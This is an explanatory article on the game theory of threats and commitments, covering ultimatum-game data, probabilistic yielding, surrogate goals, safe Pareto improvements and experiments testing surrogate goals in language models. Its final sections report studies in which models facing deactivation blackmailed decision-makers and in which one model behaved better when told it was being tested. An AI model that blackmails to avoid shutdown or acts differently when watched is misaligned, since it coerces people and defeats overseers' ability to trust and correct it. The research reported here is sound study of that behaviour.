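Soto argues that sufficiently intelligent agents won't necessarily find a way out, because some tasks become harder as the agents become more capable. A stronger player of the board game Go can beat a human more easily, but not a copy of itself. Similarly, more intelligent agents can find better ways to cooperate and also better ways to take a little more than their share.

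*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a later post about artificial superintelligence, originally argued that an agent could easily avoid a rival's influence by making its own commitment before simulating the rival. Within days, the author reported a "potentially fatal flaw" in the argument. The author still made a more modest claim that if both sides race and their demands overlap slightly, the proposed solution could keep the overlap from turning into a disaster.

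DiGiovanni still expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict on the whole, since aggressive demands are risky and a wider range of agents will accept fair ones. He objects to the claim that good decision theory guarantees this.

### The ultimatum game

So far the target has had to either always concede to a committed threatener or never concede, but it could also concede some of the time. The ultimatum game is the simplest place to study this. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the division. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything.

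A responder who only wants money should accept any offer above zero, and a proposer who expects this will offer as little as possible. But in ultimatum game experiments published in 1982, Werner Güth and colleagues found that responders turned down low offers even though doing so cost them money.

Many later experiments found the same pattern. Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen combined 75 results from 37 papers in a 2004 meta-analysis. Proposers offered 40% of the money on average, and responders rejected 16% of offers. They rejected fewer offers when the share was larger or when there was more money to divide. They were less willing to accept when the experimenters used the "strategy method", in which responders state in advance how they would answer each possible offer. People may therefore be more willing to refuse when choosing a policy than when they face an actual offer.

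*Social preferences across different populations* (Cochard, Le Gallo and colleagues, 2021), a more recent meta-analysis, describes a similar pattern. Most proposers offer an equal split, and most responders reject offers of 20% or less. Cochard and colleagues note that proposers may make high offers because they fear rejection rather than out of kindness. If so, the responders' willingness to reject wins them better offers, as a policy of refusal is meant to do. Responders also hold out for more when dividing a loss instead of a gain, which is closer to the position of someone facing a threat.

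A responder who rejects an offer in the ultimatum game gets nothing, which is what she would have had without the offer. But a target that refuses a committed threatener ends up worse off than if the threatener had stayed away.

### Yielding some of the time

A responder who rejects everything below an equal split gives proposers a good reason to offer one, but gets nothing whenever a proposer offers less. Yudkowsky has suggested that the responder can recover some of that loss by accepting an unfair offer with a probability just low enough that the proposer would have done better, on average, by offering an equal split.

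Let F be what the other party gets from the fair outcome, G what it gets if the target yields, and D what it gets if the target refuses. If the target yields with probability p, the other party's expected payoff is pG + (1 − p)D. The unfair demand doesn't pay as long as this is less than F, which means that

p < (F − D)/(G − D).

Suppose a proposer has $10 to divide, the responder thinks $5 each is fair, and the proposer offers her $4. Then F is 5, G is 6 and D is 0, so she should accept with a probability just below 5/6, or about 83%. The proposer then averages slightly less than $5. The responder averages about $3.33, whereas she would get nothing if she rejected every unfair offer. If he offers $1, he would keep $9, so she should accept just under 5/9 of the time.

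The table compares these limits with responders' behaviour in two experiments. *Moral Emotions and Social Economic Games in Paranoia* used a modified game in which the players had sometimes contributed different amounts to the sum they were dividing. *Lower dorsal striatum activation in association with neuroticism* measured responders' brain activity and personality as well as their choices.

| Share offered | Limit under the rule | Accepted in *Moral Emotions and Social Economic Games in Paranoia* | Accepted in *Lower dorsal striatum activation in association with neuroticism* |
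|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 83% | 81% | no figure |
| 30% | 71% | 58% | 43% |
| 20% | 63% | 38% | 24% |
| 10% | 56% | 27% | 12% |

In both experiments, responders accepted unfair offers less often than the rule allows. In the paranoia study, a proposer who offered 10% would have kept about 25% of the money on average, compared with 49% by offering an equal split. Responders could have accepted many more low offers without making them more profitable than an equal split. These are group averages, so they don't show that any individual randomised. But a proposer who can't tell which strangers will refuse faces the same odds as if each of them did.

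The rule works best when a refusal would be a disaster for both sides. In the game of Chicken above, tossing a coin to decide who swerves would give each driver an average of 2. If one driver commits to going straight instead, F is 2, G is 5 and D is −100. The limit is 102/105, so the other driver can swerve about 97% of the time and still leave him worse off than the coin toss would have. She then averages about −4, compared with −100 if she never swerves.

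It would also help the recipient of a letter in Mechanical Blackmail. The blackmailer gains $1,000 if he pays, loses $1 million if he refuses, and gets nothing if she leaves him alone. He can therefore pay about 99.9% of the time without making the blackmail profitable. His average loss is then roughly $2,000, compared with $1 million if he always refuses. Schwarz thought it insane to accept ruin to avoid a small payment, but here the recipient would do so only about 0.1% of the time.

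The running example is less encouraging. The threatener gets 0 if it makes no threat, so F is 0. The threatener gains 30 if the target concedes and loses 10 if it follows through, so the limit is 10/40, or 25%. A target that concedes just under a quarter of the time loses about 82.5 on average, compared with 100 if it always refuses.

How much the rule helps depends on how much the threatener would lose by carrying out the threat. The next table varies that loss and keeps the other numbers the same.

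| Threatener's cost of following through | Highest safe chance of conceding | Target's average loss per threat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 97.7 |
| 10 | 25% | 82.5 |
| 30 | 50% | 65 |
| 90 | 75% | 47.5 |
| 270 | 90% | 37 |

If carrying out a threat does the threatener little harm, even occasional concessions make threatening profitable, so the target must refuse nearly every time. In Schwarz's example, the victim can keep a ruinous secret by paying $1. If exposing him costs the blackmailer only 10 cents, he can pay at most about 9% of the time without making the blackmail profitable. In communal blackmail, the rule may not help at all. A threatener that gains more from frightening onlookers than it loses by punishing a refuser has a D above zero, so it profits from the threat even if the target never concedes.

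Still, a smaller loss per threat reduces the policy's total loss when some threats get through. Compared with an agent that concedes to ten threats, the policy breaks even at about 3.6 threats instead of three.

### What the rule needs

The target has to know the threatener's payoffs. Suppose it believes the threatener would lose 10 by following through, and concedes 24% of the time. If the threatener would actually lose only 5, it gains 3.4 on average by making the threat, so the target's rule attracts threats. A threatener facing this rule therefore has an incentive to exaggerate how much following through would hurt it, whereas against an agent that judges each threat separately, it would want following through to look easy. If the target knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs, no probability of conceding above zero is safe, so it has to refuse.

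The threatener has to know the target's probability of conceding and believe that the target will abide by the result of the die roll. If the result is to refuse, the target would still lose less by conceding. If it would concede anyway, it yields to every threat and the die makes no difference. The target therefore needs something to hold it to the result, such as a binding device or a view of rationality on which refusing is the right act.

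Past behaviour is weak evidence of how likely an agent is to concede. In the running example, an agent that concedes 40% of the time would make threats profitable. Yet after four threats there is almost an even chance that it will have conceded at most once, which is also what an agent using the correct odds would probably have done. The target could show its odds by publishing its procedure and using a public lottery, but many people would object to a government that drew lots over a hostage's life.

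The rule also needs a figure for the fair outcome. In the running example it was 0, because the threatener was owed nothing. If the threatener were owed 15 and demanded 30, the limit would rise from 25% to 62.5%. If it were owed the full 30, the target could always pay. An agent using the rule doesn't have to classify every demand as either a threat or a legitimate claim, because it can treat an exaggerated claim as something in between. But it still has to decide what it owes, and the other side may disagree.

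Players who honestly disagree about what is fair then sometimes lose the whole sum. If the proposer thinks a 6:4 split is fair and the responder thinks 5:5 is, they lose it one time in six. If the proposer thinks 8:2 is fair, they lose it three times in eight. They could avoid these losses by revising their ideas of fairness after each rejection, but an agent that does so rewards whoever refuses to compromise. Keeping their ideas of fairness fixed prevents this, but they then repeatedly fail to agree.

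People's ideas of fairness also depend on more than the amounts. *Fairness overrides reputation* gave responders the same 8:2 split in games that differed in what else the proposer could have offered. They rejected it most often when the alternative was an equal split, and less often when the alternative was for the proposer to keep everything. A threatener could exploit this by first making its demand look like the kindest option it has left.

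Even with all of this in place, the rule discourages only a threatener that adapts to it. DiGiovanni argues that proposals to "just commit to a fair demand" need one of two assumptions. The first is that nearly all agents in high-stakes bargaining will settle on the same policy, but agents that share a decision theory may still weigh evidence differently or have learned to bargain against different opponents. The second is that the opponent will choose its best response to the target's policy, but the target has deliberately avoided adapting to its opponent, so it can't safely assume that the opponent will adapt to it. If a threatener in the running example has committed itself regardless of the target's policy, a target that refuses loses 82.5 on average without preventing any threats.

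An earlier proposal by Yudkowsky, which DiGiovanni also examines, is meant to limit the damage when two sides make incompatible demands. Each side starts with the outcome it considers fair, say 100 for each. If the other side refuses, it offers a series of outcomes that are increasingly worse for both, with the larger loss falling on itself, such as 98 for itself and 99 for the other, then 96 and 98. The two series should eventually meet at a bargain that is wasteful but better for both than a fight. Neither side gains by starting from a greedier idea of fairness, because any extra concession it obtains comes with a loss of its own.

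DiGiovanni objects that an agent may refuse to take part in the procedure if it expects its rival to back down without it. If the agent joins, the rival will know that a clash would no longer be a disaster, and may demand more. The rival could promise to demand no more than it would have without the procedure, but to make that promise credible, it would have to prove how it would have behaved in a negotiation that never took place.

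## Redirecting threats, and testing language models

Another way to limit the damage from threats is to give the agent a surrogate goal, an extra goal that leads threateners to target something whose loss harms nobody the agent serves.

### Caring about burned money

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) illustrates surrogate goals with two business rivals, Alice and Bob. Bob has handed some of his decisions to an AI agent. Alice might threaten to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. Before she makes any threat, Bob makes his agent care as much about Alice burning $100 of her money as it would about her spending $100 on the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, and the agent is just as likely to give in.

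Suppose that leaving the market would cost Bob $200 and earn Alice $200, and that the advertisements would cost Bob $500 in lost business.

| What happens after the threat | Bob, if Alice threatens advertisements | Bob, if Alice threatens to burn money | Alice, in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent gives in | −$200 | −$200 | +$200 |
| The agent refuses and Alice drops the threat | $0 | $0 | $0 |
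| The agent refuses and Alice follows through | −$500 | $0 | −$100 |

A surrogate goal changes only Bob's loss after a refusal. If the agent gives in half the time and Alice follows through after 60% of refusals, Bob's expected loss falls from $250 to $100. Alice expects to gain $70 with either threat, so she loses nothing by switching. Bob's remaining loss comes from concessions, which a surrogate goal does not prevent.

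Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, an early version of the proposal, describes an agent that fears being killed and decides to care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. An extortionist can then threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill the agent.

Baumann argues that the surrogate goal should make threats neither more nor less profitable. If it made them less profitable, threateners might punish the agent for adopting it, and they would aim the punishment at what the agent originally valued. If it made them more profitable, the agent would receive more threats. Refusing threats does make them less profitable, so Baumann suggests adopting the surrogate goal before a policy of refusal. Any punishment for refusing might then be aimed at the surrogate goal.

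Bob also doesn't need to know how strong Alice's position is. If he instead paid her a fixed sum to leave him alone, he would have to estimate how much she could otherwise extract.

The plan works only if Alice believes that the agent cares about the burned money. Once she has switched to that threat, Bob would like his agent to refuse every time, since refusing no longer puts his business at risk. If Alice suspects that he has told it to refuse, she will go back to threatening him with advertisements. Bob therefore needs to give the agent a goal that he can't secretly remove and that Alice can check.

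The agent is similarly tempted to hide the goal, because anyone who learns about it can use it to make a threat. Baumann suggests announcing the change before making it, or building the goal into an AI system from the start. If Alice still doesn't believe in the goal, she threatens advertisements and the agent responds as it always would have, so Bob is no worse off than he was without the surrogate goal.

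### Safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal is a special case of a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how a game is played that leaves no party worse off, however the original game would have gone. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, define it for players who let representatives act for them. Let G be the original game and G′ the game that the players tell their representatives to play instead. Write Π(G) for the outcome the representatives would reach in G. Then G′ is a safe Pareto improvement on G if, for every player i,

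uᵢ(Π(G′)) ≥ uᵢ(Π(G)) with certainty.

Here uᵢ is the player's own payoff, even if the representatives have instructions to score outcomes differently. Because the improvement is certain, the players don't have to agree on what would have happened in G. By contrast, neither driver in a game of Chicken will accept a coin toss as an improvement if each expects the other to swerve.

Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand it. A country that sends an army can invade one that doesn't, so by default both send armies. If both also demand the desert, they fight a devastating war. The countries can instead tell their commissions to send no army, but to score two conflicting demands as if they still led to war.

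| Who demands the desert | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs the commissions use without armies | Countries' real payoffs without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same dilemma as before, so they should make the same demands. If they clash, the countries get 1 each instead of −3. The fictional −3 has the same purpose as the agent's concern about burned money. Without it, the commissions would have less reason to avoid a clash and might demand the desert more often.

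This argument depends on two assumptions about the representatives. First, they never choose a strictly dominated action (one that does worse than some other action whatever the other side does), and removing such actions doesn't affect how they play. Second, they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and in the scale and starting point of each player's payoffs.

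Either assumption can fail. Representatives who can make further commitments, or who meet repeatedly, may have reason to choose a dominated action. Names can also affect the choice, because people often settle on an option that stands out. A commission might treat a war more seriously than an unarmed quarrel with the same score.

The countries must also make their instructions conditional on each other. Otherwise one could send an army while the other kept its promise to stay unarmed. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that conditional instructions can sustain any safe Pareto improvement, provided the default play would give each player at least the payoff that the others can't prevent it from getting. But finding an improvement may be difficult. Under the two assumptions, deciding whether a game has one is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large game.

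Sometimes only one side needs to change its instructions, as with Bob and Alice. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, two robots with different owners share a resource. The first robot gains by stealing from the resource no matter what the second does, so the second restricts access, which slows both down. The robots also disagree about which project to work on.

The first owner can forbid her robot to steal and make it value the projects as it would if access were restricted. The second robot then does better by allowing free access. Both owners gain, whichever projects the robots choose. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that people with a reputation for resisting coercion could accept a change like this, because it doesn't exploit them.

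*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) also allows the players to pay each other. In its version of Chicken, the drivers get −9 each if neither swerves and 3 each if both do. If only one swerves, he gets 1 and the other gets 5. The second driver can also concede, which gives him 0 and the first driver 8, but he never would because swerving is always better for him.

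Before playing, each driver writes "dare" or "swerve" on a slip of paper, and the slips determine what they do. If the first writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second concedes and the first pays him 3, so they get 5 and 3 instead of 5 and 1. If both write "dare", they crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve, which gives each an average of −2 instead of −9.

In every case, a driver's new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. If the drivers agreed never to crash, writing "dare" would be less risky, so each would have more reason to do it. Keeping some risk of a crash preserves the original incentives. In simulations with randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that safe Pareto improvements were substantially more common, and larger, when payments were allowed than with earlier methods.

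Players with firm expectations about each other may still want a way out of a conflict. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies computer programs that can read each other's code. In its example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting between their principals. Each principal's favourite slot is worth 3 to that principal and 1 to the other, a third slot is worth 1 to both, and failing to meet is worth nothing. If each assistant insists on its own principal's favourite, the meeting doesn't happen.

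A renegotiating program first works out what would happen if both programs followed their default strategies. If the result is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise they keep to their defaults. The two assistants could use this method to agree on the third slot whenever their defaults would clash.

DiGiovanni and colleagues show that each player expects to do at least as well with some renegotiating program as without one. They also show that players should be willing to renegotiate at least to the point where each gets the lowest payoff it could have in any efficient outcome. In the meeting example, that payoff is 1 for each player, and the theory can't guarantee more.

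The first result assumes that a rival won't punish a willingness to renegotiate. If two programs fail to agree on an improvement, the rival's program must treat a renegotiating program exactly as it would treat the same program without the ability to renegotiate. A rival that bargains harder when it sees this ability would violate the assumption.

### How redirection can fail

If Bob's agent cares equally about the advertisements and the burned money, Alice has no reason to prefer either threat and may still choose the advertisements. Bob could make the agent slightly less willing to give in to threats of advertising. But if Alice doesn't notice or understand the surrogate goal, she will threaten advertisements anyway, and the agent will refuse more often than Bob wants.

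The threatener could also make both threats at once. Baumann thinks this is less likely if the surrogate threat can be made larger, because a threatener who wants to frighten the agent more could threaten to make a bigger platinum sphere instead of adding a death threat.

Another difficulty is that the target may not know what each threat would cost the threatener, a problem Baumann (2019) sets out to model in *Surrogate goals and private information*. Suppose burning the money costs every rival $100. The advertisements cost one rival only $80 overall, because they also attract customers, but they cost another $130, because Bob might sue. The first rival will prefer to threaten advertisements. Bob could tempt her to threaten burning the money instead by making his agent more willing to give in to that threat, but this would make threats even more profitable for the second rival, who already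 finds burning cheaper.

An extortionist can also threaten several people at once, for example by threatening to kill a woman whose relatives want her to live. If each relative has adopted a different surrogate goal, a threat to make one platinum sphere frightens only one of them, so the extortionist may prefer the death threat. Baumann suggests that people whose original goals overlap should choose surrogates that overlap to the same degree. But each person may do better by choosing a rarer surrogate that attracts fewer threats.

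The same problem arises when a threatener punishes one target to frighten others. Burning money won't frighten onlookers who don't care about it, so the threatener has to inflict the original harm.

The agent may also pursue its surrogate goal when nobody is threatening it. For example, Bob's agent might spend his money campaigning against an art installation in which the artist burns banknotes. To avoid this problem, Baumann chose a precisely sized platinum sphere as the surrogate, because such spheres almost never occur by themselves. The agent could instead care about the surrogate only when someone uses it in a threat, but it would then have to distinguish threats from trade, and any mistakes would affect its ordinary behaviour.

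Baumann also considers a surrogate that the agent's principal would welcome, so that carrying out the threat would do some good. For example, Bob's agent could dread Alice giving $100 to Bob's favourite charity. An agent that hated such gifts even when no threat was involved would be especially harmful, and Baumann regards this version as particularly fragile.

An agent that can change its own goals may not keep a surrogate. Once it cares about preventing platinum spheres, it has a reason to protect that goal from threats by adopting a second surrogate, or to remove the goal so that nobody can exploit it. Baumann proposes making the agent value keeping its new goals, though he notes that this could prevent changes it should make for other reasons. An updateless agent may not need to change its goals at all. If taking threats against the surrogate seriously is the best policy by its original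 goals, it follows that policy.

### Testing surrogate goals in language models

The paper that describes Bob and Alice also tests whether language models can respond to a surrogate threat as they would to an ordinary one. This resembles Oesterheld and Conitzer's assumption that representatives play equivalent games the same way, but with stories instead of payoff tables.

Oesterheld and colleagues built 101 scenarios by filtering and correcting ones that GPT-4 generated. In one, a fraudulent company called ScamCo wants a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its online directory. In the ordinary version, ScamCo threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumours about the restaurant. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. Every scenario also has a pointless version, in which the threatener would do something irrelevant, such as spending the money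 baking pineapple pizzas.

The researchers asked the model whether the target should give in. They collected 20 answers for each scenario, because a model's answer to the same question may vary. They asked again when a model declined to answer, and dropped a scenario if they still couldn't get 20 answers.

The researchers had to adjust the prompts before the test could work. In early trials, some models seemed inclined never to give in, which would have made matching their responses trivial. Some, including strong ones, often gave in to pointless threats as much as to ordinary ones. The researchers suggest that models may have learned this from text in which even strange threats usually have a purpose. If someone threatens to bake nine very salty loaves unless they are paid $100, a reader may assume that the target has some reason to fear this.

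The final prompts told the models to ignore threats that were harmless or not credible and to give in to highly effective ones. The models' willingness to give in therefore partly reflects these instructions, and the experiment doesn't measure how easily they would do so without them.

The researchers compared four methods:

1. They explained surrogate goals in a prompt and told the model to adopt one.
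2. They fine-tuned a model, which means training it further on examples, so that it would answer surrogate threats as models had answered the corresponding ordinary threats.
3. They divided the task into three separate requests. The model first checked for a threat to burn money, then rewrote it as the ordinary threat, and finally answered the rewritten version.
4. They used the same three steps, but fine-tuned a model to do the rewriting.

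In the three-step method, the input to the model that makes the final decision contains no mention of surrogate goals. If the input showed that the threatener would only burn money, the model might refuse because the user would come to no harm. Bob is likewise tempted to refuse once Alice switches threats. If the first two steps work perfectly, the model must be equally likely to give in to either kind of threat.

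The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 69 scenarios and tested it on the other 32. For the rewriting step, they used 71 scenarios for training and 30 for testing. Examples written by GPT-3.5 itself worked better than those written by the more capable GPT-4.

### The error measure and the results

For each scenario, let p₀ be the probability that the original model gives in to the ordinary threat, and p₁ the probability that the altered model gives in to the surrogate threat. The error is (p₁ − p₀)², averaged over the scenarios. An error of 0.001 corresponds to a difference of about three percentage points.

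Random variation makes this error look larger than it is. Suppose both probabilities are exactly 0.5. Two sets of 20 answers will usually contain different numbers of concessions, and the squared difference between their rates will average 0.025. The square root of that is about 0.16, which would suggest a difference of about 16 percentage points when there is none. The researchers therefore subtracted an estimate of the random variation. This corrects the average, but can produce a slightly negative estimate when the true error is close to zero.

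| | Simple prompt | Fine-tuning | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching responses to surrogate threats | Much worse than the others | Best | Close second |
| Leaving responses to ordinary threats unchanged | Poor | Very good | Very good |
| Not giving in more often to pointless threats | Varied between models | Generally good | Good |
| Typical change when money might burn without a threat | Just over 5 points with written reasoning, over 10 without | About 9 points | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |
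| Effect on ability tests | Large drop for some models | Little or none | Little or none |

The fourth row comes from 1,216 additional scenarios in which the model could save money from burning but nobody had made a threat. Some were deliberately tricky, such as a bush fire "threatening" a house with cash inside. The three-step method did best here because a model that finds no surrogate threat answers the original question as usual. Fine-tuning matched the surrogate threats slightly better but changed more of the model's other behaviour. If an agent rarely receives threats, those side effects may matter more than the better match.

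The ability tests covered general knowledge, mathematics and programming. Claude 3 Opus did much worse with the simple prompt, apparently because it declined to answer more often, while the similarly capable GPT-4 did not get worse. The simple prompt also lowered a few models' scores on a test of truthfulness, but the other methods did not.

The researchers also asked the models whether they agreed with statements expressing various attitudes and goals. The methods had little or no effect on their answers, although the simple prompt made GPT-4 refuse to answer far more often. Only 197 of the roughly 2,200 statements received valid answers from every combination of model and method, so this comparison could have missed some changes.

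The three-step method worked badly on GPT-3.5. The model often refused to rewrite the threats, and only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable results. The tested models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may behave differently.

The experiment is good evidence that developers could make those models treat two simple threats alike. It doesn't show that a threatener would choose to burn money, because no threatener in the experiment had to choose. The models also had only two possible answers, whereas a real business could respond to hostile advertisements by running favourable ones. It isn't clear what the equivalent response to burning money would be.

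### Deterring models that make threats

Language models can make threats as well as receive them. In 2025, Lynch and colleagues reported that models facing deactivation blackmailed decision-makers. *Agentic Misalignment Deterrence*, a follow-up study from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, tested whether telling a model the probability of an audit would deter it. The stated probability was 0%, 5%, 10%, 50% or 95%.

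Harmful behaviour fell by 18 to 49 percentage points across Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and R1 as the stated probability of an audit rose. That probability also came up more often in their written reasoning. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them.

This response resembles yielding to a threat, because the agent gives something up to avoid a possible penalty. But an extortionist threatens harm to obtain a concession, while an audit discourages the model from harming other people, and a model that refrains from blackmail gives up only something it had no right to take.

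*Factors of extortion scenarios* describes a harder case, in which a law punishes people for failing to help in an emergency. For a selfish person who would otherwise walk past, the law fits a simple definition of extortion because it threatens a loss unless they give up time or effort. People accept it because the average person is better off where such laws exist. An agent built to resist extortion should still respond to penalties like these, so a model's better behavior under audit doesn't show that it would also give in to an extortionist.

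An audit may deter a model without making it care about its victims. The same study tested warnings that blackmail would lead to layoffs in the engineering team or to the deactivation of other AI agents. The models generally acknowledged these consequences, but the warnings didn't consistently change how often the models caused harm. If a model behaves well only because it expects an audit, it may behave badly when it doesn't expect one.

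The researchers also told the models that the situation was a behavioural test. Harmful behaviour barely changed in Opus 4 and fell somewhat in R1. In Sonnet 4, it fell as much as it had when the probability of an audit was high. Sonnet 4 could therefore look safer in a test it recognises than it would be in use.

### What a test should vary

To test how a model responds to threats, a tester has to change the threat and check whether the response changes for the right reason. Suppose the threatener demands 30, threatens a loss of 100 and is 50% likely to follow through. The table shows what the three kinds of agent should do when the tester changes one feature at a time. The last row replaces the threat with an accident that is equally likely to cause the same loss.

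| Version of the test | Yielding agent | Refusing agent | Indifferent agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original threat | Concedes | Refuses | Refuses |
| Threatened loss is 50 | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Probability of follow-through is 20% | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Demand is 60 | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Threatener will bake pineapple pizzas instead | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
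| Protection from an accident costs 30 | Buys it | Buys it | Doesn't buy it |

A model that concedes in all of the first five versions is responding to the form of a threat and ignoring what is at stake. Models did this in some of the early trials with pointless threats. If a model always refuses, only its response to the accident can show whether it cares about the loss.

The tester should state the probability that the threatener will follow through, because models may otherwise disagree about whether the threat is a bluff. With that probability fixed, changing how much the threatener would lose by following through should not affect a yielding agent's decision. If it does, the model may be replacing the stated probability with its own estimate.

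Twenty answers to one scenario give only a rough estimate of how often a model concedes. If the true rate is half, the observed rate will typically be off by about 11 percentage points. Testers need many scenarios or more answers for each. They also need to check the wording, because some models in the surrogate-goal experiment took "burning money" to mean wasting it, and so gave in to pointless threats.

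Surrogate goals require each ordinary threat to have a surrogate version with the same demand, the same probability of follow-through and the same downside for the threatener. This becomes difficult when third parties are involved or the target has more than two possible answers. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat. The test could also let those agents choose which threat to make.
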